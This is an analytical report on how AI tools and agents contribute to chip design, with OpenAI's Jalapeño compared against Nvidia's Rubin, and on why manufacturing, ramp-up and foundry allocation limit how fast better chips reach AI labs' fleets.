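Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, is the best-known AI tool for chip layout. It decides where to put the macros in a block of a chip, which are mostly memory units and are much larger than logic gates. A neural network reads the circuit as a graph of components and connections, then places the macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then fills in the gates, and AlphaChip receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it learns to make placements that score better. Google first trained it on blocks from earlier chips so that it would not start from nothing on a new one. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts,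 who needed months.

Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs. According to Google DeepMind in 2024, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. The wires in those blocks were on average 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 per cent shorter, respectively, than in layouts by Google's engineers. Shorter wires save energy and make timing requirements easier to meet, but a chip with 6 per cent less wire in some of its blocks is only slightly better overall.

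Critics disputed whether AlphaChip beats conventional software. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that a commercial Cadence tool usually did better. They found the same for simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak baselines and that AlphaChip had benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software.

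Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested on outdated designs. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum describing the method in more detail. Outsiders can't repeat the most relevant comparison, because Google keeps its TPU designs secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the tool is useful there, but weaker evidence that a rival with the best commercial software would be at a disadvantage.

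AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve code. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Google used it to rewrite the code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and it found unnecessary bits to remove even though engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. However, Google DeepMind's paper reports that software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

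AlphaEvolve had a clearer effect on software. It sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out an operation on a chip, by 23 per cent on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Google could use the faster kernel immediately on its existing TPUs.

### Agents that design whole chips

The first complete processors designed automatically were very small. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a 2023 paper, describes a processor that a computer generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. It ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from 1991. NYU Tandon announced in *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* that its researchers had manufactured the first chip designed in conversation with a language model.

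In 2026, several groups went further. The start-up Verkor described a processor in *Design Conductor* and an accelerator for language models in *Design Conductor 2.0* (both Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Another start-up, Architect Labs, presented a low-power accelerator in *Redwood* (2026). *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports on a one-person project with a small team of agents. Wang, Mao and colleagues used ChipOmni to design a processor.

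| System | Task | Time | Human part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor | Simple RISC-V processor | 12 hours | A 219-word list of requirements | Layout at 1.48 GHz |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | Accelerator for the attention step of language models | About 80 hours | About a page of instructions, plus existing software to imitate | Layout for an FPGA at 125 MHz |
| Redwood | Accelerator for robots and similar devices | Under two weeks | Two architects wrote the specification | Runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz |
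| Hickey's agents | Small RISC-V processor, with compiler | Five weeks | One expert directed the work | Tape-out on a shared community run |
| ChipOmni | RISC-V processor with memory and peripherals | 16 sessions | A written specification | Layout at 25 MHz that passed the final checks |

An FPGA is a chip whose logic and wiring engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It lets them try out a design without making a new chip, but it is much slower than a chip built for that design. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions, with plenty of public documentation and test software.

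Design Conductor worked much as a human team would. It wrote a proposal, reviewed it, and built and tested each module. It then compared the whole processor with a reference simulator, instruction by instruction. In one test, the processor wrote to the wrong register. Design Conductor traced the error to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and proposed a fix. It also took several variants through layout before choosing the fastest.

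The agent sometimes mistook hardware code for an ordinary program that runs line by line, and once wrongly concluded that fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. The requirements also had to be precise, because the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor when they didn't limit clock cycles per instruction. The layout used an academic 7-nanometre process model that no factory offers, and its clock speed fell short of the required 1.6 GHz.

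Two months later, the new version of Design Conductor used models released in April 2026 and could work out much of the architecture itself. Verkor simulated its accelerator with a complete 36-layer language model, but had only enough servers for 64 tokens of context. That is a very light test for a circuit that manages stored context, given what *AIChipBench* found about errors in stored values. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the main bottleneck. The only remedy they had found was for the human designers to think through the main constraints beforehand.

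ChipOmni ran without human help once started and fixed 82,385 rule violations in the layout's wiring. But its timing target was easy, since a 25 MHz clock ticks every 40 nanoseconds and even the slowest path had about 24 nanoseconds to spare. The layout is also small, with around 224,000 standard cells (the ready-made gates that software assembles into a circuit), while a leading AI processor has more than 100 billion transistors.

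Architect Labs says that Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small module for robots, and use about 47 per cent less power. This compares measurements of the Nvidia module with a projection for a Redwood chip on Samsung's 8-nanometre process (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The more interesting result may be that the system could take a changed specification, verify the new design and have it running on the FPGA in under 48 hours.

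In December 2025, Zang and colleagues wrote that no agent based on a language model had yet taped out an industrial-grade chip without human involvement. That still appears to be true. Hickey sent a processor to manufacture without any human-written RTL, but the design is modest, and an expert in formal verification directed the agents throughout. Nobody has manufactured ChipOmni's layout. Architect Labs expected AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge processes later in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*, but human architects write the specification in the company's method.

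AI agents can speed up chip design even when a human directs them. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing. One person working this way could oversee a great deal of engineering. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 months now. They base this partly on tests with a larger processor, in which Design Conductor fixed faults as well as it had in the small one, but fixing faults in an existing design is much easier than proving that a new one has none left.

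### How long Jalapeño took to design

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better guide to what a leading lab can do, because it is a large commercial chip and OpenAI used its own models to help design it. The chip taped out in November 2025. OpenAI says this was nine months after initial design, and SemiAnalysis says it was about 16 months after the first team members were hired.

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, dates the architectural concept to late 2024. It counts the nine months from the first RTL code, which puts their start at about February 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that hiring began in mid-2024. It also mentions a different nine months, from tape-out to the benchmark results of August 2026.

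Sixteen months is the fairer figure for a lab starting from nothing. Nine months may be closer to what an existing team needs for its next chip, though that team also has to work out an architecture before it writes code. Krishna and colleagues' range of 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip probably includes planning, so by the sixteen-month figure Jalapeño was perhaps 2 to 20 months faster than usual.

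Good teams have worked this fast without language models, so the short schedule alone can't show that AI speeds up chip design, though SemiAnalysis takes it as evidence that it does. Google's engineers designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, and it was in use by 2015. That chip was much simpler and used an older process, but it too was a new design for a narrow purpose.

Jalapeño had similar advantages. OpenAI designed it from scratch, didn't have to support old software, and could draw on Broadcom's experience and reusable logic. OpenAI's hardware team also had relevant experience, as its leader, Richard Ho, worked on Google's TPUs and co-wrote the AlphaChip paper. OpenAI attributes the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise and its own models, but doesn't say how many months each saved.

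### What AI contributed to the chip

OpenAI says in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification cycles, and optimised the arithmetic circuits. According to ServeTheHome, the shorter cycles let engineers make major changes until the day they froze the RTL. This matters for a chip whose workload keeps changing, because designers can wait longer before committing to a design.

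The team used an internal OpenAI model together with XLS, an open-source language and toolset for describing hardware at a higher level than RTL. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) offers some support for this approach, finding that agents did particularly well when they used such tools to generate RTL and then refined it.

AI made the matrix units about 10 per cent smaller and the vector units, which handle other arithmetic, about 8 per cent smaller. Even if matrix units filled the entire die, shrinking them by 10 per cent would make room for only 11 per cent more. They fill only part of it, so the gain for the whole chip must be smaller. The result is still useful because it improved on the work of experienced engineers, and OpenAI says it allowed them to fit more computing into the chip on schedule.

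Any time AI saved may be worth more. The energy efficiency of the best AI chips doubles about every two years, so finishing a chip six months earlier is worth about as much as making it 19 per cent more efficient. OpenAI froze the RTL in 2025, so the models that helped with the design date from 2025 or earlier. The agents of late 2026 might save more.

The largest gains that OpenAI has measured came after tape-out, in the chip's software. Its AI wrote kernels for selected parts of its open model GPT-OSS, and they ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. If those parts took up half of the running time, a 1.8-fold speedup in them would make the whole model about 29 per cent faster. AI also helped the team get three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels, and OpenAI's coding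 agent Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers.

New chips have often lacked good software because programmers have spent years tuning theirs for Nvidia's GPUs. AI can now do much of that tuning for an unfamiliar chip. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that spent 12 days optimising three kernels for an accelerator from the South Korean company FuriosaAI, whose programming language has little documentation. The optimised kernels ran 9.3 times as fast as the official versions, and each took at most 1.25 times the clock cycles the chip needs just to move the model's weights. Chun works at the cloud company Fluidstack, so this ability is not confined to frontier AI labs.

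### How good the finished chip is

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models, mainly by how many tokens each chip can process per second per kilowatt of rated power.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Ratio per kW | Ratio per packaged chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
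| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The last column follows from the power ratings, which are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Per packaged chip, Jalapeño is about as fast as Blackwell or somewhat slower. But each Blackwell package has two large processor dies and Jalapeño has one, so Jalapeño does about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much work per die. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI currently has too little data-centre power, which makes work per watt the most important measure. If OpenAI could not get enough wafers, work per die would matter more.

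Jalapeño was also faster, completing requests on the same models at 1.7 to 3.6 times the speed. These tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and SemiAnalysis warns that long sessions with AI agents put more strain on a system.

Part of Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell comes from suppliers, because it uses a newer TSMC process and HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's next platform, Rubin, has both, and SemiAnalysis considers it the fairer comparison. Compared with Rubin results published in July 2026, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar.

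Rubin achieved its results with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Jalapeño did not use it. SemiAnalysis estimates that the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could move well ahead once OpenAI adds it. But Rubin's software was also at an early stage and will improve, and some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom charging lower margins than Nvidia.

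Jalapeño's peak is about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, while Rubin's is between 15 and 19 trillion, depending on its power setting. Since the peaks are so close, much of Jalapeño's technical advantage must come from keeping its arithmetic units busy. Its designers gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory and a fast separate network for the most common exchanges, so the cores spend less time waiting for data. The published accounts credit AI with smaller circuits, faster iteration and better kernels, but not with this architecture. The architecture reflects OpenAI's knowledge of how language models run, which a lab could have without AI that designs chips.

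OpenAI took all these measurements on the first version of the chip, A0. SemiAnalysis reports that the next version, B0, improves performance per watt by roughly 25 per cent. That is probably a bigger gain than the one from AI's savings in circuit area, although AI may also have helped with the revision.

### Manufacturing and the next generation

None of this work changed how a factory makes transistors or memory. TSMC developed the process that Jalapeño and Rubin share. AI does help with some manufacturing calculations. Nvidia's cuLitho software, which TSMC was moving into production in 2024, computes mask patterns much faster than older programs, and Nvidia says generative AI then doubled that speed. But no foundry has publicly credited AI with leading the development of a new process node.

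AI-designed chips have barely begun to run the models that help design their successors. *Redwood* reports that a Qwen model running on the accelerator helped design the accelerator's successor, which Architect Labs calls an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Jalapeño samples have run one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab, but the chip has not yet supplied much of the computing for any design project.

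OpenAI's second-generation chip was deep in development in August 2026. It could show more clearly what AI adds, because the hiring is done, the software exists and the available models are much stronger than those of 2025. But OpenAI can also reuse parts of Jalapeño, so even a much shorter schedule would not by itself show how much time AI had saved.

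## How long a finished design takes to become a large fleet

OpenAI taped out its Jalapeño chip in November 2025, and SemiAnalysis reports that most of the chip's 2027 production will come near the end of that year. Large numbers of chips will therefore arrive about 25 months after the design was finished, while the design itself took at most 16 months.

The industry calls this stage new product introduction. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele (2025) analyses it step by step for GPUs on existing process nodes, because its speed determines how strongly gains in computing power can lead to further gains. Negele concludes that companies could probably shorten the process further by spending more on it than currently makes economic sense.

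### From tape-out to the first chip

The foundry first makes the masks. Light spreads around the tiny shapes on a mask, so a direct copy of the layout would print distorted circuits. Software calculates altered shapes that will print correctly on the silicon. Machines then draw these shapes on the mask plates with electron beams, and technicians inspect the plates and repair defects. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large inference processor, puts mask-making at two to three months for the most advanced processes.

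The factory then builds the chip one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They clean and measure the wafer before starting the next layer. They build the transistors first, then the wiring on top. Because each layer must be finished before the next can start, extra machines let a factory process more wafers but do little to speed up any single wafer.

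*Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) puts wafer processing at 12 to 20 weeks, with the most advanced processes taking longest. Zihao Wang cites similar figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in 2021 gave an average of 12 weeks, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

Packaging takes about six more weeks in Ning and colleagues' model. It can't start until every part has arrived. Jalapeño needs a processor die from one version of TSMC's N3 process, an input/output die from another, and stacks of HBM4 memory, so a delay to any of these delays the chip.

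These steps take seven to nine months in total, but Jalapeño was faster. SemiAnalysis wrote in late August 2026 that engineers had been working on actual silicon for only three months, so the first chips must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out. A foundry can save time by starting on the transistor layers while still making masks for the wiring. The November tape-out date also refers to the design of the whole package, so OpenAI may have sent the processor die to TSMC earlier.

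Another way to save time is to pay for priority. A wafer spends much of its time in the factory waiting for machines. Suppose a chip has 80 layers and each takes a day and a half, or 17 weeks in total, but machines work on the wafer for only a third of that time. Without any waiting, the wafer would take less than six weeks. Foundries sell priority for small batches, known as rush lots or hot lots, which go to the front of the line at every machine.

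Giving some wafers priority makes other customers wait longer. It changes who waits but not the total waiting time, as long as no machine stands idle while wafers are waiting. If 5 per cent of wafers skipped every line, the rest would wait about 5 per cent longer. If 30 per cent skipped, the rest would wait 43 per cent longer, and the rush lots would start to delay one another. The wait is often longer than this because operators may keep a machine empty for a rush lot that is about to arrive, and the factory loses that machine's output in the meantime.

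Rush lots are therefore useful mainly for samples. A typical lot has 25 wafers, which hold about 1,500 dies of Jalapeño's size before losses to defects. That is plenty for testing, but a fleet may need a million.

### From the first chip to volume

When the first chips come back, engineers start bring-up, checking that the chip powers on, that its clocks and memory links work, and that it gives the right answers across the voltages and temperatures it will run at. Zihao Wang distinguishes this from production screening, which tests every unit for defects, and from reliability qualification, which stresses sample chips to see how long they last. A chip that passes one of these may still fail another.

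Qualification takes months, though much of it can overlap with other work. A standard reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The boards and racks need their own tests. Meta puts new hardware through engineering validation, design validation and production validation before mass production, according to a 2025 post for the engineering conference series @Scale. Production validation checks that the factory can build the product reliably.

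Testing the first chips usually reveals faults, and the foundry then has to make a revised version, called a stepping. If a fault is only in the wiring, the foundry can keep the masks for the transistor layers, and sometimes it can finish wafers it has set aside half-made. A change of letter in the stepping's name, as from A0 to B0, usually means that the transistor layers have changed too, so the foundry has to start new wafers. Jalapeño's B0 was in the factory in August 2026. If the wafers take 20 weeks and packaging takes six, finished B0 chips should arrive by early 2027.

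The production ramp comes next. In the model by Ning and colleagues, the time from an order to the last processed wafer is:

time in the factory = (wafers ahead in the queue + wafers ordered) ÷ wafers per month + processing time

Suppose a lab wants a million chips the size of Jalapeño. About 60 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, the lab needs around 33,000 wafers. If the factory starts 5,000 wafers a month, it takes almost seven months to start them all. With 20 weeks of processing and six weeks of packaging, the last chips are ready almost 13 months after the first wafer starts, even with no queue. If 10,000 wafers for other customers are ahead of the lab's on the same machines, the lab waits two more months.

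Ning and colleagues usually assume there is no queue, so their published times are optimistic. They also had to estimate most of their inputs, because foundries keep the real figures secret. Their model is more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting dates. In one comparison, they found that a factory could deliver ten million copies of an old Apple phone processor soonest on a 28-nanometre process, which is several generations out of date. An AI lab could use an older process to get chips sooner, but those chips would do much less work per watt.

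A factory's output of good chips also rises as its engineers learn. Ning and colleagues use this formula for the share of dies that work:

yield = (1 + die area × defect density ÷ 3)⁻³

Halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimetre raises the yield of an 8-square-centimetre die from 49 to 69 per cent, giving 40 per cent more defect-free chips from the same wafers. Large AI chips are less sensitive to defects than this calculation implies, because designers include spare parts. OpenAI can switch off faulty cores and memory channels in a Jalapeño chip and still use the rest.

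Installation is the last step. Workers assemble the chips into trays and racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test them again. Good design can make assembly quick. Nvidia says the trays in its Vera Rubin racks have no cables, fans or hoses, and that this greatly shortened an assembly job that used to take hours. Arranging a data centre with enough power takes much longer.

### Why Nvidia's Rubin arrived so much sooner

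Nvidia's Rubin GPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño use the same family of TSMC processes and the same generation of memory, and their packages taped out a month apart. Nvidia sells Rubin as part of the Vera Rubin platform, which also includes its Vera processor.

| | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Package tape-out | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| First deliveries or deployment | August 2026 | Planned for late 2026, in small numbers |
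| Large volume | By October 2026 | Planned for late 2027 |
| Time from package tape-out to volume | About 12 months | About 25 months |

*Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describing the late-2026 stage as "small prototype development". Tan expected production to rise during 2027 and reach "full tilt" in the first half of 2028. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to run 10 gigawatts of computing on its own chips by 2029. If 60 per cent of that power reached the chips and each drew 700 watts, as Jalapeño does, OpenAI would need more than eight million chips.

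Rubin is already selling in large numbers. Nvidia declared the platform in full production in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. In August, when shipments were beginning, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* called the expected ramp the fastest in Nvidia's history. Nvidia met the $20 billion forecast, according to Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Even so, Rubin supplied less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for that quarter, which ended on October 25.

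Part of the gap comes from which date is counted as the start. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* shows that the Rubin GPU had its masks and was in production at TSMC in August 2025, two months before the package taped out. The article says a complex chip typically enters production in 9 to 12 months if it needs no new stepping, and Rubin fits that range. Jalapeño will probably reach volume with its B0 stepping, which means the revised chip has to go through the factory again.

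Nvidia also had far less to set up. Vera Rubin is the third generation of the same rack design, and Nvidia says suppliers in more than 350 factories were ramping up production of its parts. OpenAI and its partners have to prepare a new chip, board, rack and network together. Nvidia can also order large quantities in advance because it knows it will find buyers, and its existing orders give it a place in the suppliers' schedules.

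Slow software development doesn't seem to explain the gap. SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño's software was maturing faster than Rubin's, and at some settings Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. OpenAI had good results from Jalapeño in August 2026, but Nvidia had Rubin chips to sell. OpenAI was among the first customers for Rubin and planned to deploy it at scale in the third quarter of 2026, before it expected to have even a small number of its own chips in service.

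The 2019 overview *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* says that designing a chip, manufacturing it and installing it in a data centre often takes 18 to 24 months. By that standard Jalapeño isn't especially slow, since OpenAI hired the first team members in mid-2024 and plans to deploy a few chips about 30 months later. The long stage comes after the first installation, when production has to grow from prototypes to millions of chips.

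### What faster design can save

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and then Jalapeño's 25 months to reach volume, for a full cycle of 43 months. If AI halved the design time to nine months, the cycle would take 34 months, which is only 1.26 times faster. If AI designed the chip instantly, the cycle would still take 25 months, which is 1.7 times faster.

The same improvement in design speed is worth more to a company that manufactures quickly:

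| Tape-out to volume | Full cycle with 18-month design | With 9-month design | With instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 months, like Jalapeño | 43 months | 34 months (1.26 times faster) | 25 months (1.7 times) |
| 12 months, like Rubin | 30 months | 21 months (1.4 times) | 12 months (2.5 times) |

A lab doesn't have to finish one cycle before it starts the next. OpenAI was far into the design of its second chip before its first had entered volume production. A single team that needs nine months per design instead of 18 can finish twice as many designs, even though each one still takes 25 months to reach volume production. Frequent designs would keep the fleet closer to the latest ideas. But if a chip takes a year to reach full output and a new design arrives every nine months, the factory keeps switching to the next chip before the current one gets there.

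Overlapping the cycles also doesn't shorten the slowest part of the feedback loop, which is the wait for a new design to arrive in volume. The AI that helps with the second design runs on whatever chips the lab has at the time, so the first design contributes little until then. This wait is the delay *D* in the equation for the loop's strength. In his 2023 takeoff speeds report, Davidson set it at one year. That figure averages improvements that need new factories with others that don't, and it leaves out the months or years before the new chips make up a large share of all computing.

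One year is a good estimate of this delay for Rubin, but it is too short for a lab's first in-house chip and much too short for any improvement that needs a new factory. Longer delays make software relatively more important.

A shorter design phase also lets a team base its chip on more recent AI research. According to the 2019 overview, AI chips need to stay in service for at least three years to pay for themselves, so their designers have to predict what AI will look like two to five years ahead. A team that can start nine months later and still deliver on the same date has nine more months of research to draw on. For a specialised chip, that could matter more than the shorter cycle time.

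### How quickly a better chip improves the fleet

Even after volume production begins, most of the lab's computing comes from older chips. Suppose that a lab's fleet doubles in size each year, and that from today every chip it adds is 1.5 times as good as the old ones. After one year, half of the fleet is new:

(1 × 1 + 1 × 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25

The fleet does 25 per cent more work than it would have done with the same number of old chips. After two years, one chip in four is old and three are new:

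(1 × 1 + 3 × 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1.375

The gain is now 37.5 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the old chips become a smaller part of the fleet. The gain rises sooner if the fleet grows faster. If the number of chips tripled each year, the gain after one year would be 33 per cent.

The example overstates the gain because it assumes that every new chip uses the better design from the first day. In practice, the lab keeps buying other chips for a while as production of the new one ramps up. If only half of the chips added in the first year used the new design, the gain after that year would be 12.5 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency triples each year, and at that rate software research produces the same gain in less than six weeks.

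The calculation changes if the lab has enough chips but not enough electricity, which SemiAnalysis says is OpenAI's situation. Data-centre operators can add chips much faster than they can add grid connections, cooling and backup power. Some, including xAI at its Colossus 2 data centre, now install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid.

A lab that is already using all the power it can get has to remove an old chip for each new one it installs. Suppose the new chip does 1.5 times as much work on the same power. Each swap then adds only half an old chip's work, whereas a data centre with spare power could keep the old chip and gain the new one's full output. Replacing a quarter of the fleet raises the total by 12.5 per cent. To get the full 50 per cent, the lab has to replace every old chip, including many that still work.

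The benefit of a better chip design depends on which resource runs out first. If power is the scarce resource, efficient chips are very valuable when new power becomes available. For the chips alone, 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 143,000 Jalapeños. On OpenAI's figures for the DeepSeek R1 model, the Jalapeños would do 1.7 times as much total work, but the lab would need twice as many packaged chips, with memory for each. If packaging were the scarce resource, the GB300 would be the better choice, since one GB300 does more work than one Jalapeño on that model.

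If the lab's power supply doubles every year and all the added power goes to the new chips, the gains are again 25 per cent after one year and 37.5 per cent after two. In that case, the schedule for power stations and grid connections limits how fast the fleet grows, and a faster chip factory would not help.

### When existing factories are not enough

Everything so far assumes that the chips come from existing factories. A lab that wants many more chips than those factories can make has to wait for new factories. Ning and colleagues estimate that construction takes three to four years before production can begin. TSMC's first Arizona factory, announced in May 2020, took about that long, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

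A new factory opens below full capacity. Its owner is still installing machines, and engineers have to adjust them until enough of the dies work. The first wafers also take the usual months to process. A lab that used a software lead to raise money for a new factory today would be unlikely to get many chips from it before 2030.

Expanding an existing plant is quicker than starting a new one, because the building, staff and suppliers are already there. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics that support more production at existing factories. The two suppliers make substrates, the small circuit boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the system. Extra substrates produce more AI chips only if there are also enough wafers, memory and packaging lines.

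### How far AI could shorten the wait

Chen predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that many chip projects will shorten to six to nine months. OpenAI went from first code to tape-out in nine months, which suggests this is realistic for design. Chen adds that production constraints will then appear much sooner. Whether AI can also remove those constraints depends on why each step takes time. Some steps are mostly calculation, some are physical processes, and in others the wafers or chips mostly wait.

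| Step | What AI could speed up | What stays physical | What money could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Calculating the shapes | Writing and inspecting the plates | Waiting for mask-making machines |
| Wafer processing | Scheduling and fault detection | Depositing and etching each layer | Waiting, for small rush lots |
| Packaging and test | Choosing which tests to run | Joining dies and testing each unit | Waiting for packaging lines |
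| Bring-up | Writing software and tracing faults | Measuring real chips | Waiting for boards and test equipment |
| New stepping | Finding faults before tape-out | Another trip through the factory | Waiting, again with rush lots |
| Qualification | Planning tests and analysing results | Running chips hot for weeks | Time lost by ordering wafers only after the tests |
| Ramp | Finding the causes of defects | Processing thousands of wafers | Waiting for capacity |
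| Installation | Planning and troubleshooting | Building, wiring and cooling | Waiting for power, by generating it on site |

Mask calculation is the clearest example of computation done after tape-out. Nvidia's Costa reports in *Semiconductor Industry Accelerates Design Manufacturing With NVIDIA Blackwell and CUDA-X* that cuLitho software speeds it up by as much as 25 times on Blackwell GPUs. Further speedups would save little calendar time. If calculation took one month of a three-month job, even an infinitely fast computer would save only that month. *ZettaLith* suggests designing chips from highly regular, repeated structures, which would also reduce the amount of calculation.

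AI can help less on the factory floor. Zihao Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the throughput of some factory equipment by 3 to 5 per cent. Processing 5 per cent more wafers doesn't mean finishing each one 5 per cent sooner, and the factory's total output may not rise if other machines are the bottleneck. AI may be able to speed up testing more. In a study at the chip company NXP, researchers proposed dropping between 42 and 74 per cent of the tests for some devices. The tests differ in length, so the percentage of time saved could be quite different, and dropping the wrong test could let faulty chips through.

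Wang also works through three scenarios for 2027 to 2031, with invented inputs, in which the project from the start of design to a qualified chip becomes 1.16, 1.47 or 2 times as fast. In the most optimistic scenario, AI makes initial design eight times as fast and verification four times as fast, but shortens manufacturing by only 9 per cent. Wang assumes that manufacturing and qualification take 30 per cent of the original schedule. For a fleet, the work after tape-out takes a much larger share of the schedule, nearly 60 per cent in the 43-month example, so the same gains in design would save proportionally less time.

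AI's best chance of saving months after tape-out may be to improve the work done before it. Wang writes expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus the sum, over all possible setbacks, of each one's probability multiplied by the delay it causes. If a new stepping delays volume production by six months and a typical chip needs one, better verification that avoids half of these steppings saves three months on average. That is more than the fastest possible mask calculation would save. An AI lab therefore shouldn't always use faster verification to tape out sooner, because an extra month of checking is worthwhile if it prevents a six-month delay.

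Suppose AI saved Jalapeño's successor one month on masks, two on bring-up and qualification, and six by making a second stepping unnecessary. The time from tape-out to volume would fall from 25 months to 16. With a nine-month design phase, the full cycle would take 25 months instead of 43, making it 1.7 times as fast. With instant design, it would be 2.7 times as fast. These gains are substantial but far smaller than the 50-fold speedups that design software companies report for single tasks.

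Nvidia's Rubin went from package tape-out to volume in about 12 months, four months less than even this optimistic case. OpenAI might therefore gain more from keeping the same rack, suppliers and partners for its next chip than from using AI in the factory. Keeping them the same takes experience and money, and Nvidia has had more of both.

A lab could also spend money to overlap the steps. It could order thousands of wafers before it had finished testing the samples, and throw them away if the tests revealed a serious fault. That would be reckless for an ordinary chip company, but a lab that expects a large advantage from getting chips six months earlier might accept the risk. This is one example of spending more than is normally economic, and Negele thinks such spending could speed up the process.

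A lab that pays to skip the queue takes capacity from other customers. TSMC can rush a few hundred wafers for one lab without much harm to the others, but to rush tens of thousands it has to delay someone else's order. The customers it would delay include Nvidia and the lab's own rivals, who can pay for priority too.

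## Who gets the output of shared factories

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and OpenAI all use TSMC, and in 2026 their main AI chips moved to the same N3 process family, which Apple and other companies also use for phone and laptop chips. TSMC can't fill all of these orders, so how many chips an AI lab gets depends heavily on how TSMC divides its output.

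### How a foundry divides its capacity

TSMC starts planning who will get its wafers years before delivery, when customers forecast which chips they will make and how many. It doesn't auction the wafers or publish rules for sharing them out. TSMC also consults its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that will run the finished chips. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained why the company doesn't simply add up the forecasts. He said he believes every customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If five AI companies each expect to win half the market, their forecasts add up to two and a half times the market.

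TSMC therefore discounts the forecasts and checks whether customers will be able to use the chips. Wei said it looks at the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language transcript of that month's earnings call. A lab that wants a larger allocation needs land and electricity as well as a good chip.

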